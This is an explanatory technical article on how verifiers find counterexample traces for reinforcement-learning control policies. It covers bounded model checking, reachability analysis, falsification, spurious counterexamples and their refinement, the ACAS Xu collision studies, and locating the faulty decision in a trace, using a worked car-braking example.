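# Counterexample traces from failed verification of learned policies

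## Learned policies, specifications and counterexample traces

A policy is a function that picks an action in each state of a system. For a car, it might take the distance to the nearest obstacle and the current speed, and return a braking force. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm produces this function by adjusting the weights of a neural network, or the splits of a decision tree, until the resulting actions collect a high reward, usually in simulation. Verification comes after training and is a stricter test. It checks whether every run that the finished policy can produce has some precisely stated property, such as never hitting anything. If some run lacks the property, the verifier usually returns evidence of the failure, called a counterexample. For properties of whole runs, the counterexample is typically a trace, an alternating sequence of states and actions that ends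 in the violation.

A high reward is a poor substitute for verification. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) compared the two on CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. None of the tested policies with near-maximal average return passed verification for the full 200 steps, and one could be proved safe for only the first 27. A failed proof is weaker evidence that a policy is unsafe than seeing the pole fall, because the verifier's calculation may have been too coarse.

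### The policy in its environment

A policy only maps states to actions, so the verifier also needs an environment model, a function f that gives the next state for each state and action. Policy π and model f together form the closed loop, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), in which each action affects the state that the policy meets next. The start set S₀ holds the states in which an episode may begin. From each start state, a deterministic loop produces exactly one trace: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Small errors can add up over the steps of the loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every single step and still violate safety over a long horizon.

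A car approaching a wall is an example small enough to work through by hand. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, both whole numbers. Each action changes v by +1 (accelerate), 0 (coast) or −1 (brake), but v never goes below 0. Then d falls by the new v, and the car crashes if d is below 0. The policy accelerates if v is at most 2 and d is at least 6, and otherwise brakes, except at (7, 3), where it wrongly accelerates. Episodes start in one of nine states, with v = 2 and d from 6 to 14.

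From (9,2), for instance, the car accelerates to (6,3), then brakes to (4,2), (3,1) and (3,0). It stays there because braking at speed 0 changes nothing.

Real benchmarks have the same structure. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified an emergency-braking controller whose state is again distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second), with a new braking command twenty times a second over 238 steps. This controller never receives the true distance, only a perception network's estimate from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, so the environment model has to supply images as well as physics. They generate the images with a network trained on simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee relates this network to the camera it replaces. This caveat applies to failures as much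 as to proofs, because a verifier's counterexample is always a trace of the model.

Many models also include chance or disturbance. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add a perturbation from a fixed set at every step, so one state and one action can lead to several next states. A single start state then has many traces, and a counterexample must record which disturbances occurred as well as where the episode began. Policies with memory need a similar addition. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) call these policies stateful in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Their networks carry over information from earlier observations, so the same observation can produce different actions. The car has neither disturbances nor memory, so its nine start states give nine traces.

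### What a specification demands

A specification separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. König and colleagues work with two patterns, both up to a horizon of n steps. An invariance property requires the system never to leave a safe set:

for all s₀ in S₀ and all t ≤ n, the state sₜ lies in the safe set.

A bounded reachability property requires it to get somewhere in time:

for all s₀ in S₀ there is some t ≤ n at which sₜ lies in the goal set.

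Negating the two formulas shows that a trace from a single start state is enough to refute either one. To refute invariance, the trace has to leave the safe set at only one step, but to refute reachability it has to miss the goal at every step up to n. Many tasks combine the two patterns. *Closing the Loop* defines a system as safe if every trajectory enters the goal set at some step and none enters an unsafe state at any step, so a trace that violates either condition shows that the system is not safe.

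For the car, one specification is "never crash", which means that d stays at 0 or above. It fails from exactly one of the nine start states.

| Step | State (d, v) | Action | New speed | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 2) | accelerate | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | (7, 3) | accelerate | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | brake | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | brake | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | (−2, 2) | none: the car has crashed | | |

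In the other eight traces, the car stops between 0 and 3 units from the wall. In the failing trace, the car is touching the wall at speed 3 at step 3. Anyone watching would call this a crash, but the specification still holds because d is 0, not negative. The time of the violation therefore depends on how the specification is worded as well as on how the car moves.

A safety property, such as "never crash", requires that something bad never happens. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) states that a finite prefix of a trace can always refute a safety property, because no continuation can undo the violation. A finite prefix cannot refute a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually, because some continuation will still satisfy it. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*,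 Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) describe a safety violation as a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state and a liveness violation as an infinite trajectory that never contains a good one.

An infinite trace can be written down finitely if it ends in a loop. Suppose the car's task were to park right at the wall, so that it eventually stands still at d = 0. The trace from (9,2) fails this because it runs through (6,3), (4,2) and (3,1) to (3,0), where braking keeps the car at (3,0) forever. Verification researchers call a finite stem followed by a cycle a lasso. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) recounts a result of Vardi and Wolper that any finite-state system that violates a formula of linear temporal logic has a violating path of this kind. In a deterministic closed loop, this is because an infinite trace through finitely many states must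 eventually return to one it has already visited, and from there it repeats.

The result does not carry over directly to systems with infinitely many states, such as controllers that work on real-valued distances and speeds. A deadline avoids this difficulty, because a finite trace can refute the claim that the policy reaches the goal within n steps. However, the counterexample is less informative, since a missed deadline looks the same whether the policy is slow or never reaches the goal. For example, if the car must stand still within five steps, the trace from (14,2) is a violation because the car is at (3,1) and still moving after five actions, even though it stops one step later.

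Richer requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to true-or-false statements about states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A single step into the busy conference room violates this specification. An endless patrol that never visits the break room also violates it, but only a lasso can show that violation. Signal temporal logic, a related logic for real-valued signals, also gives each trace a number that measures how far it satisfies or violates the formula. For "always d ≥ 0", this number is the smallest distance on the trace, which is −2 for the crash and 0 for the trace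 starting at (6,2), which satisfies the formula with no margin.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier may prove that every trace satisfies the specification, refute the specification with a counterexample, or run out of time, memory or precision and leave the question undecided. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annual competition for neural-network verifiers scores these outcomes. A correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must support its claim with a counterexample. The organisers run that input through the network themselves and ignore the output the tool recorded. They can't check the opposite claim this way, because no single input can show that a violation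 doesn't exist.

The emergency-braking benchmark gives rare evidence of what an undecided verdict means. Akinwande and colleagues divide the start set into 10,000 cells and verify each separately. On the greyscale version, an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak had proved 2,669 cells safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. The newer procedure settled all of the undecided cells, finding 3,867 safe and one unsafe, which brought the totals to 6,536 proved and 3,464 refuted. On that system the undecided cells almost entirely reflected a weakness of the earlier method, though this may not hold for other systems. Settling them took about 1,030 of the run's 1,043 GPU-hours. On the colour version, 1,825 cells remain undecided, 1,822 of them because the procedure had not yet reached them.

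Some tools report only two verdicts and count undecided cases under one of them. König and colleagues, for example, call a policy either safe or unsafe. Their verifier tracks a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, so a "safe" verdict is always proven, but an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong. Some of the policies they label unsafe are therefore undecided in the stricter sense, and a counterexample that exists only in the verifier's approximation is spurious. Falsification, by contrast, searches for failures, often by simulating many runs, and Manganaris and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee when it finds none. Its only possible verdicts are therefore "refuted" and "undecided". Because proving and refuting call for different techniques, some verifiers run both. whiRL 2.0, the tool in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*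 (2021), pairs a method suited to refuting a property with one suited to proving it.

Papers use the label "SAT", short for satisfiable, in opposite ways. Mazouni and colleagues use it for a policy that meets its specification. Mandal and colleagues use it for a policy that violates its specification, because it means that an input satisfying the description of a failure exists. The competition follows this second convention.

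### The forms a counterexample takes

The smallest counterexample is a single input to the policy. Many verifiers check one decision at a time and ignore the environment. Given a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, they look for an input in the first set for which the policy produces a forbidden output. For the car, the property might be "never accelerate at speed 3 or more when the wall is 7 or fewer units away", and the counterexample is the input (7,3). Marzari and colleagues regard this step-wise verification as the most mature and most scalable kind. But someone had to know beforehand that accelerating at (7,3) is wrong, and the counterexample does not show that any episode reaches that state. If episodes never began at d = 10, the same input would still violate the step-wise property, but the car would never crash.

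A finite trace connects a permitted start to the violation through every intermediate action. For goals without a deadline, the counterexample is instead a lasso, a stem leading into a loop that can repeat forever without reaching the goal. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), an exchange format for software verifiers, stores liveness violations this way, with a concrete trace for the stem and a description of how the program keeps returning to the head of the loop.

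Verifiers that handle continuous states often return a region instead of a single trace. The counterexamples of König and colleagues are boxes in the state space, or tilted shapes called zonotopes, and each carries the history of actions that led to it, much like a trace. A region can show that a failure is systematic when a single trace might make it look like an accident. It can also overstate how much of the state space is unsafe. In the emergency-braking work, one confirmed failing trajectory is enough to mark its whole cell as unsafe, even though other states in the cell may be harmless. For example, a cell that covered the car's starts at d = 9, 10 and 11 would be marked unsafe, although two of the three starts are safe.

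The most ambitious approach to finding counterexamples is to list every input on which the policy picks a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues say such a list could help with debugging, retraining and data collection, but calculating it exactly takes a great deal of computation as networks grow. In a comparison they reproduce, the exact calculation took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, while an approximate method called PREMAP covered 91% of the unsafe region in about 13 seconds.

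Some specifications cannot be refuted by a single trace. For example, if at most one episode in a hundred may crash, a counterexample has to be a set of crashing traces whose probabilities add up to more than 0.01.

### Reading the failing trace

The table shows much, but not all, of how the car failed. The episode began at (10,2), the policy accelerated twice and braked twice, and the violation occurred on the fourth action. Readers can check each row with two small sums.

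The first question is whether the trace is real. Here the arithmetic is exact, so the model can certainly produce it. If the verifier approximates, someone has to check that the model can produce the trace. Even then, the trace may not be possible on a real road.

The trace also doesn't identify which action was wrong. The car crashes right after braking, but braking was the most cautious action available, so it was probably not the mistake. Two accelerations come before the brake, and the trace lists all three actions in the same way. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a fault as a state-action pair that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, where a state is safe if some safe policy exists from it. Applying this definition requires knowing what other actions would have led to, and the trace contains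 only the actions that the policy took.

In this example, a line in the policy's description explains why it accelerated at (7,3). A trained network has only weights in place of that description, and the trace records the network's output without showing how the weights produced it.

The trace also doesn't show how common the failure is. One of the nine start states leads to a crash, but the verifier had to check the other eight to establish that, and the trace doesn't include their outcomes. Even the full count would not give a crash rate, which depends on how often episodes start at (10,2).

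## How a verifier finds a counterexample, and how to tell whether it is real

Most counterexamples for learned policies come from one of three methods. Bounded model checking uses a solver to search for a trace of limited length that violates the specification. Reachability analysis tracks sets of states through the closed loop and reports any set that contains a state violating the specification. Falsification runs simulations until one violates it. The method determines which of several possible failures the verifier returns and whether that failure could be an artefact of the calculation.

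### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking extends step-wise verification from one decision to several. A step-wise query asks whether any input that satisfies a condition P produces an output that satisfies a condition Q, which describes the unwanted behaviour. The tool makes k copies of the network and joins them into one large network, whose inputs stand for k successive states of the system. P now requires the first state to be a permitted start and each later state to follow from the one before it, given the action that the network chose there. Q requires at least one of the k states to be a failed state. Written as a formula, the question is whether there are states x₁, …, xₖ such that

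I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)),

where I is true of start states, T of permitted transitions and B of failed states. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, built the tool whiRL, the forerunner of whiRL 2.0, around queries of this kind.

If the solver finds suitable values, they form the trace. If it proves that none exist, no trace of up to k states violates the specification, but a longer one still might. For the braking car, the solver finds no counterexample with k = 4, because the crash at (−2,2) is the fifth state of the trace. With k = 5, it returns the trace that starts at (10,2).

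The car has only one failing trace. When there are many, the solver returns the first one its search finds, which may not be typical or severe. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it as time permits. A user who raises k by one each time gets a shortest violation, because the earlier queries have ruled out anything shorter, but the choice among equally short traces is still arbitrary.

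For a goal without a deadline, the verifier searches for a lasso, a path that loops back to an earlier state, with k states, none of them good. However large k is, this method misses infinite runs that never reach the goal and never repeat a state.

Verification time rises steeply with k. Eliyahu and colleagues give the worst case as 2ⁿ for one copy of an n-neuron network and 2ᵏⁿ for k copies. One of their queries took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9, it was still running after 24 hours.

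Whether the trace is real depends on the transition relation T. If T describes the environment exactly, every trace the solver returns can occur. When the environment's reactions are too complicated to write down, Eliyahu and colleagues let T allow every possible transition and perhaps some impossible ones. A proof that no violation exists within k states still holds, but a counterexample may contain a step that the system can't take.

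### What whiRL found in three networked systems

Eliyahu and colleagues tried whiRL on three published systems with small networks of 20 to 384 neurons. Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, based on recent delays and packet loss. Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each four-second chunk of a video stream, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster.

Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate on a connection with almost no delay and no loss. The solver found a counterexample at k = 2, in which Aurora keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum and then stays there. Aurora should lower its rate when there is heavy packet loss and little delay, but at k = 1 the solver found an input for which the network leaves the rate unchanged. The specification allows a run to start from any input, because a congestion controller should cope with any situation.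 The second counterexample therefore shows a bad decision but not how a connection would reach that situation.

The tool found no loop of up to ten states in which Aurora holds its rate constant forever on an excellent connection, and no loop of up to eight states in which Aurora never lowers its rate under constant heavy loss.

Pensieve's input includes the number of chunks left in the video, which falls at every step, so no state can repeat and no lasso exists. Eliyahu and colleagues instead searched for k bad states in a row. For every k from 2 to 8, they found a video between 12 and 36 seconds long in which Pensieve requested the lowest quality for every chunk after the first, although the chunks were arriving faster than they played. For none of these k did they find Pensieve persistently choosing higher quality on a poor connection. They suspect the reward function is the cause, because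 it heavily penalises interruptions in playback, but they did not test this by changing it.

DeepRM failed three of its four specifications at k = 1. In two of the failures it tried to schedule a job when processors and memory were already full. The paper is inconsistent about which of the other two specifications failed.

These traces come from modified versions of the three systems. The researchers replaced Aurora's activation functions with ones their solver could handle and retrained it, and they trained deterministic versions of the other two. They also left out the hand-written rules that some of the original systems use to override the network when it might act badly, so a deployed system might never take the action in the trace. To see whether more training would help, they checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes, and the specifications that failed at the end had failed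 throughout.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes where all the start states can lead at once. From the start set S₀, the set of states reachable after each further step is

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }.

For the car, the nine start states become (3,3) to (11,3) after one step, and the failed state (−2,2) is in S₄. When states are real numbers, the verifier can't list every state in these sets, so it encloses each set in a shape it can calculate with. That shape usually contains some unreachable states too.

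The VESPA verifier of König and colleagues works on policies that are decision trees. It first cuts each box of states along the tree's splits, so that the policy takes a single action throughout each piece. Then it moves each piece through the environment model, encloses the result in a new box and compares that box with the safe set. At the first step where any box extends beyond the safe set, the verifier stops and returns every box that does. The user sees the earliest violation that the calculation allows, which may not be the worst or the most common. For a goal with a deadline, the verifier can't return a result until the deadline, when it returns the boxes that have not fully reached the goal.

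Marzari and colleagues, who consider a single decision at a time, use a stricter rule. They count a result as a violation only when the computed output set lies entirely inside the unsafe outputs. Since the computed set contains all the real outputs, such a violation can't be spurious. But a set that is only partly unsafe counts as neither safe nor a violation, so the verifier splits the inputs into smaller regions and tries again, which in the worst case takes exponentially many attempts.

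### Falsification

Falsification needs only a simulator. The simplest version draws start states at random, runs the policy from each and checks the runs against the specification. A guided version scores each run and searches for runs with lower scores. For the car, the score could be the smallest distance to the wall, the number that signal temporal logic assigns to "always d ≥ 0". The search returns the lowest-scoring run it has found. The simulator produced this run, so it is certainly possible in the simulator.

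In the car example, a search can find no counterexample even though the policy is unsafe. The nine starts, from d = 6 to d = 14, score 0, 1, 2, 3, −2, 0, 1, 2 and 3. A search that begins at d = 8 and always moves to the neighbour with the lower score goes to 7 and then to 6, where it stops at a score of 0. It never tries d = 10, the only start with a negative score, and its result would look the same if the policy were safe.

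A simulator's traces are only as trustworthy as the test that flags them. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) starts its search at the states with the highest learned risk estimates. Five more networks measure how familiar each state is from earlier data. If a state looks familiar, the algorithm alters it to steer the search toward less explored states.

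The algorithm records a violation when the risk estimate passes a threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong in the simulation. It also doesn't check whether an episode could reach the altered state. Its results are best treated as candidate counterexamples, which an ordinary simulation from a permitted start could confirm or rule out.

### Where spurious counterexamples come from

Suppose a verifier saves work by merging the car's states (7,3) and (8,3) into one, "7 or 8 units from the wall at speed 3". The policy accelerates at (7,3) and brakes at (8,3), so the verifier has to allow both actions from the merged state. The merged state doesn't record which action belongs to which distance, so the verifier can report the trace in the middle column below, in which the car accelerates at (8,3).

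| Step | Reported trace | What the car really does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (11, 2) | (11, 2) |
| 1 | (8, 3) | (8, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (6, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (−1, 2): crash | (1, 2) |

The car actually brakes at (8,3) and stops two steps after the end of the table, just touching the wall. Every other step of the reported trace is correct, and nothing in the trace shows which step is wrong.

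Merging states with different actions is a common source of this error. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the policy's input space into cells. It observes that a cell with only one possible action adds no error from the policy, and that the error grows with the number of possible actions. The method therefore splits cells with more than one action until they reach a minimum size. Some of these cells can remain where the policy switches from one action to another.

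The shape of the set a verifier uses to represent states can also create a false crash. After two steps, the car's nine possible states fit into a box with d from 1 to 9 and v from 2 to 4. The box also contains (1,4), which no run reaches at that step. From there even braking leads to (−2,3), so a verifier that stored only the box would report a crash at step 3, one step before the real one. König and colleagues split the states by action before moving them, which avoids the error here because (7,3) is then in a separate piece.

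Even with such cuts, small errors build up over a long run. On CartPole, König and colleagues found that a typical step enlarged a box by at most 0.02% of its proper width. But a box that is even slightly too large can overlap a region where the policy takes a different action. The verifier then splits off an extra piece and tracks it along a path that no real run takes. The verifier can also use zonotopes, which follow linear motion exactly but fit the tree's splits only approximately, while boxes have the opposite strengths. Which shape produces fewer false alarms depends on the task.

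### Replay and refinement

The basic test of a counterexample is to replay it, which means running the original policy in the exact model from the trace's first state and comparing the new run with the trace. If the trace includes disturbances, the replay has to apply the same ones. For the trace from (11,2), the replay departs from the trace at step 2 and never crashes, so the trace is spurious. If a replay departed from the trace but still crashed, it would refute the specification, but the new run would be the one to investigate.

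Replay takes more care when the counterexample is a region or a sequence of merged states, because it stands for many traces. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (2018), which checks policies written as logical rules, calls such a counterexample spurious only if no trace of the original system matches it, so one safe replay is not enough to show that it is spurious. If the verifier had reported "start at 10 or 11, then 7 or 8 at speed 3, then crash", a replay from 11 would be safe even though a replay from 10 would crash.

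A spurious trace is still useful because it shows where the verifier's approximation is too coarse. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which dates from 2000 and began in the checking of hardware and software, uses this information in a loop:

1. Build a simplified system that has every trace of the original and perhaps some extra ones.
2. Look for a violation in it. If there is none, the original is safe.
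3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the original. If it is real, report it.
4. If it is spurious, make the simplified system more precise at the point where the replay failed, and return to step 2.

For the car, the replay matches the report up to (8,3). The next reported step is possible only from (7,3), so the loop separates these two states, which removes the false crash. On the next round the verifier finds the crash from (10,2) and the replay confirms it, so the verdict "unsafe" was right even though the first trace was wrong.

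The same loop can simplify the network instead of the states. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) merges neurons so that a proof for the resulting smaller network also holds for the original. If the solver finds a counterexample that applies only to the smaller network, the method undoes some of the merging. An earlier paper, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), describes how to choose which merging to undo. Its method runs both networks on the spurious input and splits off the neuron whose value the merging changed most, weighted by the strength of its connections.

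Some methods do not find their own refinements. Mazouni and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Vinzent and colleagues that takes a list of statements, such as "the distance is below 6", and groups together states for which the same statements are true. On planning problems, it was more widely applicable than bounded model checking or listing every state, but people had to supply the list of statements.

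Skipping the replay can lead to reporting a violation that exists only in the approximation. Before their simulations, Le and colleagues group recorded states into clusters, build a graph of the moves between them, and search the graph for violations. They treat any violation in the graph as certain proof that the policy is unsafe. Yet they also assume that the graph covers every state the system can reach and may include extra ones. That assumption would support a proof of safety, but it doesn't show that a violation is real, because merging states could have created the violation, as it did the car's false crash.

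### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu steers an unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft. Its original design used a large table of advisories. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace an early version of the table in a thousandth of the space. Once a second, one of the networks takes the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft as input and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The networks became a standard test for neural-network verifiers.

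Most of this work checked single decisions. One typical property required the system to command a turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this property doesn't show that the turn is fast enough to avoid a collision, or that the next advisory won't undo it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks and the aircraft together. Their specification ruled out near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

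To make the problem finite, they first rounded the system's state to a grid, so that the networks only ever receive grid values as input. After this step, called quantisation, they could determine what a network does in a region by running it on a limited number of inputs. They then worked backwards from the collisions. For each small set of colliding states, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks on the grid values there and kept the states from which the networks would have given the required advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

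Such a path is a counterexample only for the rounded system. Bak and Tran picked one point from its set of starting states and replayed the encounter with the original, unrounded networks. If the replay ended safely, they halved the grid spacings one at a time and searched again. They did not have to conclude that the whole set was safe, because if another point in it still led to a collision, the finer grid would separate the two.

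For the full range of speeds, the search needed no refinement and usually took less than a minute on a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees to find a path that also collided in the replay. When they restricted the protected aircraft to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they had to refine the grid before a counterexample survived the replay. Above 1,000 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, but this proof doesn't cover the original networks.

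They published four of the collisions in detail:

- A slow aircraft, at 140 feet per second, starts to turn as soon as a much faster intruder comes into range. It can't get out of the way in time, and the two end up 309 feet apart.
- Another slow aircraft has already left the intruder's path. The system turns it back, and the distance falls to 254 feet. Without the system there would have been no collision.
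- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second meets an intruder that starts at a different altitude. They are 498.5 feet apart when their altitudes coincide, which is only 1.5 feet inside the limit.
- An intruder at 390 feet per second, slow for these cases, collides after an encounter of 159 seconds. Late in the encounter, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction written differently, and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran suspect this jump as the cause.

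Some of these would have been hard to find by random simulation. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude. Each batch contained about 17 collisions on average, mostly between a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. When the altitudes differed at first, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one collision in about 14 batches. In the 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927.6 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

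### How often unproved regions contain a real failure

Bak and Tran replayed individual traces. In 2026, König and colleagues measured how often a region that their verifier can't prove safe contains a real failure. They used MountainCarContinuous, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The specification requires the car to reach the top within 200 steps.

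The researchers divided the start positions of six policies into 1,024 regions each. The verifier failed to prove 2,737 of these regions, and they simulated 1,024 episodes from each. In 2,698 regions, or 98.6%, at least one episode missed the goal. Over-approximation can therefore account for at most 39 unproved regions, and perhaps fewer, since 1,024 episodes can miss a rare failure. One failing episode was enough to count a region, so the figure doesn't mean that 98.6% of the starts in those regions fail.

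The CartPole results are less reassuring about individual counterexamples. In 21 cases, König and colleagues took the part of the start region that led to the first reported violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of the 21 cases, every box passed the step at which the verifier had originally reported the violation, so the original report was spurious at that step.

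The policies could still be unsafe later in the run. A separate test used 21 decision trees trained by another method, none of which the verifier had proved safe. Simulation from 100 million start states found real failures before step 200 in 20 of them. On this benchmark, an "unsafe" verdict can be correct even when the trace given as evidence is not real. König and colleagues argue that over-approximation does little harm because retraining on the counterexamples improved their policies. That supports training on such regions, but it doesn't show that any particular trace is real.

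### Real in the model, impossible in the world

A successful replay shows that the model can produce the trace, but not that the model is accurate, because the replay uses the same model. Bak and Tran's replay used the original networks instead of the rounded ones but kept the simplified flight model, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

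They chose these assumptions to favour the system, and argue that it should at least be safe under ideal conditions. This is a good reason to take the collisions seriously as design faults. A particular encounter could still turn out differently in real flight, especially one that breaks the limit by 1.5 feet. A small sensor error might change an early advisory and lead to a miss, or to a collision somewhere else.

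A model can also leave out part of the system, as whiRL's did when it omitted the rules that override the network, or allow behavior that the real system wouldn't produce. whiRL's model of Aurora specifies how the record of past measurements shifts at each step, but it doesn't calculate the next delay or packet loss from the sending rate, so the solver can set those measurements to any values the query allows. This hardly matters for the counterexample in which Aurora slows down on an excellent connection, because a connection with little traffic can easily stay excellent. A trace with heavy loss at every sending rate would need more checking, because sending less would reduce the loss on many real connections.

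Refinement doesn't remove errors of this kind, because the loop stops as soon as the counterexample agrees with the exact model, even if that model is wrong. Checking whether the model is wrong requires a test outside it, such as a more detailed simulator, the complete system with its override rules, or a controlled trial on the real machine.

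## Which decision in the trace was the mistake

The car's failing trace contains four actions, and the crash comes straight after the last one. Finding the mistake requires knowing where the other available actions would have led. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) define the mistake as the decision that took the system from a state where some policy was still certain to avoid failure to a state where no policy was, and they give an algorithm for finding it.

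### The boundary between safe and unsafe states

Their definitions allow for chance, so one action can have several possible outcomes. The value V(π, s) of a policy π in a state s is

- 1 if s is a failed state,
- 0 if s is a goal state, where the episode ends,
- otherwise the largest V(π, s′) among the possible outcomes s′ of the action π(s).

A value of 1 means that some run of π from s fails, however unlikely that run is, and a value of 0 means that none does. A run that goes on forever without failing counts as safe. V*(s) is the lowest value any policy achieves in s. The safe region contains the states with V*(s) = 0, and the unsafe region contains all the others, including the failed states. A fault is a pair (s, π(s)) where s is in the safe region and at least one outcome of π(s) is in the unsafe region.

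The braking car's best chance of missing the wall is to brake at every step. From speed v, it then moves v − 1 units, v − 2 units and so on down to 0, a total of v(v − 1)/2. A state is therefore safe exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

| Step | State (d, v) | Distance needed to stop | Region | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 2) | 1 | safe | accelerate |
| 1 | (7, 3) | 3 | safe | accelerate |
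| 2 | (3, 4) | 6 | unsafe | brake |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | unsafe | brake |
| 4 | (−2, 2) | | failed | |

The only mistake was the acceleration at (7,3). Braking there would have led to (5,2) and coasting to (4,3), and the car could have stopped from either state. The first acceleration used up some of the margin, but at (7,3) the car still needed only 3 of its 7 units to stop. Both braking actions came too late to prevent the crash, but they were correct because any other action would have made the car crash at a higher speed.

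The last action before a violation is often not the mistake, because a policy keeps acting after failure has become inevitable. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) give the example of a chain of states in which both available actions lead to the next state and the final state is a catastrophe. The mistake is the action that led into the chain, although the last transition looks like the mistake. Their method stores catastrophic state-action pairs in a table and forbids agents to repeat them, so blaming the wrong action would do harm. For the car, it would forbid braking at (0,3) and leave only coasting and accelerating. They suggest running a simulator backward from the accident to find the action that made it unavoidable, but for their own method they assume that the agent is given this information.

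Jain and colleagues also define a bug as a state from which the policy can fail although another policy would be safe. Both (10,2) and (7,3) are bugs, since the crash was avoidable from either. In their own example, a policy accelerates towards a wall, and the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, even if the turn was fine. Bugs can therefore cover most of a trace, unlike a fault, which is a single decision.

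### Working backward through the trace

Fault analysis applies the definition to a failing run in three steps:

1. Find a run of the policy that ends in a failed state.
2. Decide for each state on the run, starting from the end, whether a safe policy exists from it.
3. Report each decision that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one.

For the car, the analysis starts at (0,3), which is unsafe because all three actions lead to a negative distance. At (3,4), accelerating and coasting crash at once, and braking leads to (0,3), already marked unsafe. At (7,3), braking leads through (5,2) and (4,1) to (4,0), where the car can stand still forever. So (7,3) is safe, and the decision taken there is a fault. The state before it, (10,2), is also safe because it leads to (7,3). Working backward helps because the result for a later state often determines the result for an earlier one.

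The second step takes the most computation because an algorithm has to rule out every policy to show that a state is unsafe, whereas it only has to find one safe policy to show that a state is safe.

One approach starts from the failed states and works backward. It marks a state as unsafe if every action available in it has at least one outcome already marked, and repeats this until it finds no more such states. Schmalz and Jain call this algorithm Prop-U, and its worst-case running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the model. But their problems have up to 80 integer variables, and the number of failed states grows exponentially with the size of the problem description. Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the failed states, before it began working backward.

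Jain and colleagues' algorithm, TarjanSafe, starts from the state in question instead. It tries an action, examines each outcome in the same way, and moves on to the next action if it finds an unsafe state. When it returns to a state on its current path, it has found a loop, and a loop that avoids failure counts as safe, just as reaching a goal does. TarjanSafe can be very fast because it stops as soon as it has one safe policy and may never explore the rest of the model.

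But loops can also make TarjanSafe slow. A state in a loop is only provisionally safe until TarjanSafe has finished searching from the state where the loop began, so it can't store the result before then. If it reaches the same state by another path in the meantime, it has to examine it again. Schmalz and Jain construct a problem with d layers, where each layer has two routes to the next and the last layer leads back to the start. None of the states is unsafe, but TarjanSafe has to follow all 2ᵈ paths. With 30 layers, the problem has 62 states and over a billion paths.

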